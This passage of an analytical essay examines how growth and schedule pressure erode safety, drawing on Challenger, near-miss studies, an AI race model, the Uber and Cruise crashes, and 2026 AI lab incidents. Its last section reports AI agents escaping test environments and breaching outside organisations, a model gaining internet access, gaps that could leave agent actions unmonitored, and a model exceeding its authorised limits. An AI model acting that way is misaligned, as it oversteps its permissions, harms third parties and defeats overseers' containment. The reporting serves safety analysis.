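NASA and Thiokol already had all the records needed for that comparison. The Presidential Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, so nobody on it had the job of asking for the comparison. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers under pressure from NASA.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates ranging from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

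Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers claimed, the chance was almost 100%. The clean record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the higher one, and by the zero-failure bound it ruled out only risks above one loss in eight flights.

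A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that with a crew the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." They were stating what NASA wanted, without giving any reason to believe the rockets would fail less often.

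Officials also said the rings had a "safety factor of three", because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring failed. Feynman compared this with a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. An engineer wouldn't call that a safety factor of three, because the beam was designed not to crack at all.

Engineers also disagreed with one another. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman found that standards hadn't slipped in one part of the shuttle programme, the flight software. A separate team tested it as a hostile customer would, and treated any error they found as very serious even though nobody had been in danger. Managers had recently suggested cutting those tests because the software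 had done so well.

### Why nobody thought they were breaking the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the Commission's documents expecting to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had consistently followed it. She called the problem the "normalization of deviance". People see something the design doesn't allow for, study it, decide that it is tolerable, and then judge the next case by that decision.

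Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't look like warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances, such as the record cold of January 1985, seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it seemed to be part of how the machine worked.

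Schedule pressure made this worse. NASA stopped flights to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Senior officials also depended on the project teams for information, so each review mostly confirmed the conclusion of the one below. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organisation's layers hid how serious the problem was, even though nobody was concealing it.

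Feynman compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan rejecting the comparison because the engineers' analysis and the safe returns had convinced them that flying was safe. Both can be right, because the engineers could sincerely believe that flying was safe even though neither their belief nor the earlier safe returns made the next flight any safer.

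The difference matters more for deciding what to change. After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible and rewrote many procedures. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of tolerating falling foam. That supports Vaughan's view that replacing people isn't enough, but it doesn't cleanly test her remedy, because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority the Commission asked for.

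### Lucky escapes

By January 1986, seven shuttle flights had returned safely with damaged joints between their booster segments. That record was weak evidence that the damage was tolerable, because at the 95% confidence level it is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 35% on each damaged flight.

Experiments suggest that most people would take some comfort from a near miss. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure. But only chance separated the near miss from the failure, so they were largely rating the manager's luck. An organisation that promotes people on the basis of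 such ratings will reward some of its most dangerous decisions.

In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed all the participants the same data on how often the equipment failed, but gave only one group a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt the risk was lower and more often chose the riskier option.

Becoming more confident after an escape can be reasonable. Suppose a hazard causes disaster either 5% or 50% of the time, and both rates seem equally likely. After three escapes, a reasonable person should be 87% sure that the lower rate is right. But someone who already has good data on the failure rate learns very little from three escapes, and the participants were closer to this position. NASA's managers had poorer data, but they also had physical evidence of damage, which a count of safe returns ignores. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight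 History* points out that a programme with several near misses can look more reliable on a pass/fail count than a healthy programme with one freak failure.

The effect also depends on how people interpret a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost did. A company could therefore record how close each near miss came to causing harm, although stories of frightening escapes can also lead people to overestimate a small risk.

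### Pressure to meet a target

Managers in these experiments had nothing at stake, but records from real companies suggest that financial pressure affects safety too, at least when a company is close to a target. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined injury rates and analysts' profit forecasts for 868 US firms. Firms that just met or barely beat the forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them or beat them comfortably.

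OHS Insider, a trade publication, reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at the firms that just made it, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is about five extra injuries in a firm of 1,000 people. After controlling for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the firms that just made it.

Bad management could cause both poor profits and more accidents, but it is hard to explain this pattern that way because firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries. Firms that just met their forecasts had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending by unusual amounts, which could plausibly both help them reach a target and hurt people. The incentive to meet a forecast can be strong. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed one by one cent, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Still, firms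 weren't randomly assigned to be close to their targets, so there could be another cause.

Investors' attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance was weak and few workers belonged to unions. The two findings are compatible if firms are generally more careful when watched but are tempted to cut corners on safety in quarters when they are close to missing a target.

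Airlines provide a longer record, with more serious accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly the smaller ones. A later study by Madsen, covering 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, had results closer to those for injuries. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target, and each 10% deviation was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident, according to BYU News.

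Rose's result is about a shortage of money, and it suggests that a well-funded company is less likely to neglect safety, because it can pay for more testing, more safety staff and better equipment. But extra money helps less when a company is short of time.

### What a month of caution costs

Managers who expect enormous growth expect a month's delay to cost more. If the imaginary self-driving company from the valuation formula has a 30% chance of success, a month's delay costs it $1.5 billion. Managers who put that chance at 95% would value the same company at $576 billion and expect the delay to cost $4.8 billion.

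Suppose a month-long safety review would lower the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and a disaster would cost the company $100 billion. The review is then worth $2 billion. Managers who are confident in scaling should still launch without it if they expect a month's delay to cost more than that, while cautious managers who expect a smaller loss should wait, though both agree about the danger. Having plenty of cash wouldn't change the confident managers' decision, because the main cost of the review is the delay.

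If the disaster would destroy the company, the review is worth 2% of the company's value and the delay costs 0.8%, so both sets of managers should wait. Confidence in growth therefore makes managers less cautious mainly about disasters that the company would survive, including many that would kill people.

Confidence in the technology itself is more dangerous, because managers who thought the review would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point would skip it even with the company's survival at stake. NASA's managers were in roughly this position. They believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, so grounding the shuttle for a year to redesign a joint would have looked absurd.

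### A race between developers

A company might prefer to wait but fear that a rival won't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

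A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

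s = μ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how the chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
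|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The risk falls when the teams are less hostile, and when capability varies so much that skimping on safety gives a team little advantage. The teams are safest when they know nothing about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

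These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that every unit of safety reduces progress by the same amount, which leaves out precautions that also make a product work better. It also assumes that only first place counts and that teams choose their safety level once. Finally, it assumes that a disaster harms the team that causes it no more than it harms the team's rivals. That may be reasonable for a catastrophe that kills everyone, but not for a robotaxi crash.

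The model also assumes that the teams judge the risk correctly, so overconfidence doesn't cause its disasters. Adding overconfidence makes disaster much more likely. By the same algebra, if two fully hostile teams with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capability both underestimated the chance of disaster by a fifth, the actual chance would rise from 50% to 75%.

### What rewards caution

In reality, a company that causes a disaster can expect lawsuits, lost customers and trouble with regulators. Suppose the model adds a penalty for the team responsible, equal to a fraction F of the prize. For the two hostile teams who judge the risk correctly, safety becomes 1/2 + F/(1 + F), up to a maximum of 1. A penalty worth a quarter of the prize lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 30%, and a penalty as large as the prize lowers it to zero.

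Liability can reduce the chance of disaster, but the penalty has to be large compared with the prize. For a company pursuing a $1 trillion prize, a $250 million judgment means F is 0.00025, which lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.025 percentage points.

Safety improves a company's reputation only when customers can see it. Rose describes in a review how people worried, when the United States stopped regulating airline fares, that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on safety, which is harder for passengers to observe than legroom or meals. Concern for reputation should give airlines a stronger reason to invest in safety after a well-publicised crash than before one.

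A regulator is probably better placed to reward caution early, because it can demand internal records and suspend a permit before anyone wins a lawsuit, as California did with Cruise. In the earlier valuation example, a long suspension cost far more than a court judgment. A rule that applies to every company also removes much of the fear that a less careful rival will gain an advantage. But a regulator that depends on the company for its information can end up approving whatever the company has already decided, as NASA's senior officials did with their project team.

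### Safer systems and more incidents

Managers who are confident in scaling often have a good argument, which is that the system gets safer every year. This can be true while the number of incidents rises, because

incidents = failure rate × exposure

If the failure rate halves and use quadruples every year, the number of incidents doubles every year. The table shows this for an imaginary robotaxi service that starts with one million trips and ten incidents.

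| Year | Trips | Incidents per million trips | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 million | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 million | 2.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 64 million | 1.25 | 80 |
| 5 | 256 million | 0.625 | 160 |

By the fifth year, a passenger is one-sixteenth as likely to have an incident on any given trip, but the city has 16 times as many incidents. The company's claim that the service is getting safer and a newspaper's report that incidents are rising can both be true. The number of incidents falls only if the failure rate drops by a larger factor than use grows.

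Very fast growth makes it difficult to judge safety from crash counts, because crashes can multiply even if the cars get no worse. By one investor's count, Tesla's cars drove about 8 million driverless miles in October and November 2026, four times as many as in all the months before. At an unchanged crash rate per mile, they would also have had four times as many crashes in those two months as in all the earlier ones.

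The same arithmetic applies to rare disasters. If one incident in 1,000 is a catastrophe, the imaginary service has a 1% chance of causing one in its first year and a 15% chance in its fifth. A manager who accepted the 1% risk in the first year and watches only the failure rate may never notice that the yearly risk has grown. The shuttle had the same problem, with no improvement in its failure rate to offset the extra flights. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, going from five flights a year to 20 would shorten the average time between losses from about 20 years to about five.

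Whether the extra incidents are a reason to slow down depends on what the system replaces. If human drivers would have had 20 incidents per million trips, they would have had 5,120 over the fifth year's trips, so the robotaxis, with 160, would have prevented nearly 5,000. If an AI agent had 160 incidents doing work nobody would otherwise have done, it would have prevented none, and all 160 would be additional.

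## How Uber and Cruise made decisions about expansion and safety

Uber and Cruise each had a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, and both later left the business. Investigators saw many of the companies' internal records, so we can check what managers knew at the time and whether their plans to grow made them careless. The NTSB, which is independent of Uber, investigated that company. Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm that investigated Cruise, so the firm's conclusions need more caution.

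### What Uber knew before the crash

In early 2018 Uber was testing 40 self-driving Volvos in Tempe, Arizona. It had 254 operators there, who sat behind the wheel and were supposed to take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes several risks that Uber already knew about or could easily have discovered.

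Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes simpler, and removed the second person. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to make notes, and had no colleague to spot a hazard they missed.

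On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of her time looking down while the car was moving. If two people had each looked away that often, independently, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. The real benefit of a second person could have been smaller, because that person also had a laptop to look at, or larger, because few people would stream a television show next to a colleague.

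Uber banned its operators from using phones and had a camera pointing at them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule and fired nine. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and Uber kept records only of the checks that found one. It couldn't tell whether it had found 18 violations in 20 checks or in 20,000, so it didn't know how common or serious the problem was.

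Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from pedestrian crossings. It trained operators using motorised dummies that crossed this way, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians doing the same. Yet the software didn't treat crossing there as a pedestrian's likely goal. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept identifying the person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement.

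Uber's self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people, but nobody there had the sole job of putting these facts together. The unit had no safety department or formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

Uber had little warning of the crash from the cars' record. They had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Across all of Uber's test locations, the unit had logged 37 crashes and other incidents since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. None involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. But as with driver assistance, the record reflected how the cars and their human supervisors performed together, and Uber had changed the crew about five months before the crash.

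### The last six seconds

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, when it was about 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at that point before braking, without alerting the operator, because false alarms might otherwise make it brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

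Removing the one-second wait probably wouldn't have prevented the crash by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car that started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at a little over 30 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

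The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, when the British testing organisation Thatcham Research restaged the crash with a dummy, the standard car either avoided it or slowed down a lot.

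Uber and Volvo said their systems were incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. The companies fixed both problems in the nine months before testing resumed. That suggests Uber could have fixed them earlier, though perhaps only by delaying the tests.

Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarises the NTSB's first public findings, including Uber's statement that it hadn't enabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic driving. The final investigation showed that the braking problem was more complicated, because the car could brake fairly hard, but only when doing so would avoid a crash altogether.

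The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records show that she hadn't, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had completed the same route 73 times, and complacency is common in such repetitive work. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

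The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's possibly drug-impaired decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission to test cars with a person inside, so no official had examined Uber's plan for keeping operators attentive.

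### What happened to Uber's programme

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people again, and a new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

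Uber also reprogrammed the car to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and to remember an object's path after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the car would have hit the woman, and avoided her. Uber was therefore capable of making these fixes, although it is much easier for engineers to prevent a crash they already know about than to foresee it.

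Uber created a safety department and began building a safety-management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, which it expected to finish by 2024. In 2020 it transferred its whole self-driving programme to Aurora, another self-driving company. The NTSB had finished its investigation a year earlier, so its findings can't show how much the crash contributed to the transfer.

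### Cruise's position in October 2023

Cruise had far more evidence about its cars than Uber had about its own. It had carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since September 2021 and had charged for rides since June 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to run a paid service there 24 hours a day. It had also been preparing or exploring services in Phoenix, Austin, Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM had told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its service "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric".

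On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise says its car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward to get out of the way, dragging her about 20 feet. It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles.

That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. At the rate Tesla estimates, human drivers would hit an average of about 0.8 pedestrians or cyclists over five million miles, and would have a 43% chance of hitting none. Human drivers might do worse in San Francisco, which has unusually many pedestrians. But even a perfect record over that distance couldn't have shown what a Cruise car would do if someone were trapped underneath it, because that hadn't happened before.

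### What Cruise told regulators

In January 2024, Cruise published the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors (Cruise, 2024). The firm's timeline shows how many people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the company briefed its regulators.

| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
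| 3:45 a.m. | A director posts in a channel with 77 employees that the car seems to have moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | Over 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the movement |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to add it to Cruise's public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets NHTSA, but the video keeps failing and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging |
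| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and again nobody mentions it |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers ask whether to ground the fleet, and senior leaders decide against it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written report to NHTSA, which leaves out the dragging |

Cruise employees said they had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. This was a poor plan even with a good internet connection, because the dragging was visible in only one of the video's nine camera views. A regulator watching the Nissan hit someone could easily have missed the dragging.

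How much of the video the DMV saw is still in dispute. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees said they had shown the whole video, but one employee who attended agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played the full video but that connection problems might have kept the regulators from seeing the dragging. The firm didn't interview any regulators. Its conclusion that Cruise failed to describe the dragging aloud is better supported, because Cruise's staff admitted it.

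The firm also concluded that the evidence didn't show Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Some facts support this. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, and employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials that day. Both would be unlikely if Cruise had been trying to hide the dragging from every official.

Other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. According to notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise's rules required her approval for the first written report, which didn't mention the movement. Eight days after the crash, a paralegal filed a second report, without a lawyer's review, that listed no updates. Employees also recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, although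 some of these accounts were second-hand.

Cruise's statements to journalists are harder to excuse. Its staff kept saying well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, although senior members of the communications team knew by then that it hadn't. Quinn Emanuel found that leaders were fixated on correcting early news stories, which had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. Correcting those stories was reasonable, but Cruise could have done so without making a false statement about what happened next.

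The later federal cases went further than the law firm had. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In a November settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission makes poor communication alone a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't establish what each employee intended.

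### The decision to keep driving

Cruise engineers asked about grounding the cars until they had a software fix, but the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

There was a reasonable argument for this. Suppose the fix took a week and the fleet drove 100,000 miles in that time. At one such crash per five million miles, the chance of another that week would be 2%. But one crash is very little evidence about the rate, and at the 95% upper bound on the rate, the chance would be about 9%. Cruise could also have reduced the risk without stopping completely, by running fewer cars or avoiding the busiest streets.

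The average rate also did not reflect a specific danger. After a collision it classified as minor, the car was programmed to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to pull over. If it misclassified another collision in the same way, it could drag another person. Cruise had to weigh how rare such situations would be against how badly the car might handle them, and the five million miles were evidence only about their rarity.

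### Whether the crash or its handling did more damage

California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, the same day GM announced its quarterly results (Fortune, 2024), so we can't separate the suspension's effect on GM's share price that day from the effect of the results. Cruise then paused its driverless service in every city, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned (Michigan Public, 2024).

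Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That is probably right about the timing and much of the severity, because the DMV accused Cruise in its order of not disclosing the dragging. But the firm's assignment excluded the safety of the cars, so it couldn't judge how much trouble the cars would have caused Cruise anyway. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. By then it already had the full video, and it was also examining three other incidents. A frank briefing on 3 October probably wouldn't have prevented that investigation or the recall that followed.

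In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, on which it had spent over $10 billion. It cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, about 0.02% of what GM had spent, so they can't explain the decision. The long interruption must have hurt more, because GM kept paying for a service that had lost most of its income and its lead. But Ford had closed Argo without any comparable crash, so GM might eventually have withdrawn anyway.

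The crash damaged Uber more than the company's response to it did. Uber cooperated with investigators and halted its tests before Arizona acted. The table compares the two companies on all four points.

| | Uber, March 2018 | Cruise, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured record | About 50,000 trips on the Tempe route, all with an operator | One pedestrian injury in over five million miles |
| Pressure to expand | Wanted more test cars on the road | Seeking a larger fleet in San Francisco and services in new cities |
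| Safeguard removed or missing | Second operator, Volvo's emergency braking, regular checks on phone use | Reliable detection of a person under the car, and one person responsible for giving regulators a full account |
| What did more damage | The crash | Probably the handling, although the car's behaviour also led to an investigation and a recall |

### Did enthusiasm cause the failures?

Blaming enthusiasm for either company's failures requires evidence that confidence or a desire to grow changed a decision and that the decision contributed to the harm.

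The best evidence is Uber's removal of the second operator. Uber said the change let it run more cars, and the NTSB concluded that it made testing riskier. Linking the change to the crash requires an inference, because nobody can know whether a second person would have stopped the operator from watching her phone or seen the pedestrian in time. It seems likely, but that person might have been looking at the laptop used for taking notes.

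Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement. He wrote that Uber dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well", and he called this complacency. That may be true, but Uber told investigators that its reasons were the simpler tablet and the larger fleet. He also mentioned "widespread marketing enthusiasm" for automated vehicles, but he was describing the industry and didn't say it caused the crash.

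Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking because they expected false alarms, and they relied on a human operator to intervene during the delay. This design is evidence against the idea that they trusted the software too much. Their mistake was trusting the operator too much, after Uber had removed her colleague from the car and without regularly checking that she was watching the road.

The evidence that Cruise's ambition to expand affected what it disclosed is more circumstantial. Its leaders had already arranged to meet the head of the DMV on the day after the crash to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. That morning, a senior vice president emailed him a summary of the crash that left out the dragging, and Cruise's leaders then used the meeting to discuss the crash. The planned meeting gave Cruise an obvious reason to play down the car's role, but that doesn't prove Cruise acted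 on it, and the vice president hadn't attended the two early meetings where the dragging was discussed.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not list growth as a cause. Executives wrote that they were "under siege" from the press, and bad press threatened their plans to expand, so the desire to grow may have made them more defensive. But a company with no such plans would also want to avoid blame for a terrible injury. Nothing in the published findings shows that growth influenced how Cruise programmed the car to pull over, which directly caused the dragging.

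Both companies are also in this comparison because each had a serious crash. Other companies may have been just as eager to expand and taken similar safety shortcuts without a serious crash, in which case investigators would never have read their messages. These two cases therefore can't show how often growth weakens safety, though they can show how it might.

### Waymo as a comparison

Waymo is the obvious company to compare with Cruise. It began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise's founding, and expanded more slowly at first. California gave both companies permission for paid, round-the-clock service in San Francisco on the same day. Waymo kept its permission and built the long safety record that Cruise never had.

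This fits the view that slower growth is safer, because a company that expands gradually can find a fault while few of its cars have it. If a fault causes one injury per million miles and engineers need a month to fix it, a fleet driving 100,000 miles a month has about a 10% chance of injuring someone before the fix, compared with 86% for a fleet driving two million.

But Waymo differed from Cruise in more than how fast it expanded. Alphabet had the money to wait, and Waymo had several more years of engineering behind it. Waymo was also luckier in at least one way, because the pedestrian struck by a hit-and-run driver in October 2023 was thrown under a Cruise car rather than a Waymo. A Waymo car might have responded better, but the company's good record before then is weak evidence of how its cars would have handled such a rare situation. Waymo has also had problems with regulators, who later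 questioned whether its school-bus fix had worked. Separating the effect of speed from the effects of money, engineering and luck would require many companies that expanded at different rates, and only a handful have ever carried paying passengers without a driver.

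## How incidents, pauses and investment interacted at AI companies in 2026

Uber and Cruise both gave up their driverless cars within three years of a serious crash. The leading AI companies, by contrast, kept investors' confidence after safety incidents in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, but in November investors still valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. That month its rival Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations, completed the largest stock-market listing on record. Even with investors' confidence, both companies were cautious enough to pause some of their own work during those months.

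### The sequence from July to December

| Month | Incidents and warnings | Safety decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 11–13: OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face. 30: Anthropic discloses three breaches | OpenAI moves to contain the agents | – |
| August | 7: OpenAI warns about the cyber abilities of its next model, Astra | 18: OpenAI announces a two-week training pause. 31: Anthropic says it paused its riskier training environments | – |
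| September | 20: An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 12: Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development. 20: OpenAI pauses training again. 28: News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 29: News that OpenAI wants at least $30 billion at a value of about $1.4 trillion |
| October | 22: Outside evaluators report new weaknesses at OpenAI | 1: OpenAI resumes training | Buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fall from as much as $2 trillion |
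| November | 24: News that staff at both companies fear their unreleased models | – | 6: OpenAI has raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. 19: Anthropic lists |
| Early December | – | – | Anthropic's shares pass their first-day high |

According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated the breach and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. These breaches all happened during tests, so they are better evidence of how well the companies contain their systems than of how often customers' agents misbehave.

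By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so the count may have grown because the company was searching more thoroughly. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks the agents ran.

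### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused some work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is the top level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra.

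The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for success. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI later said the hold on that run ended on 28 August.

The new safeguards also raised running costs. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expected staff to stop the work if they couldn't dismiss a serious warning in that time.

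These measures didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, although it didn't announce this until 23 October.

During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its defences, and some of them still reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while evading its monitors. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI was judging its own work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of agent actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed everything affecting its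 production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes when they published their findings.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had begun reaching customers at the start of September.

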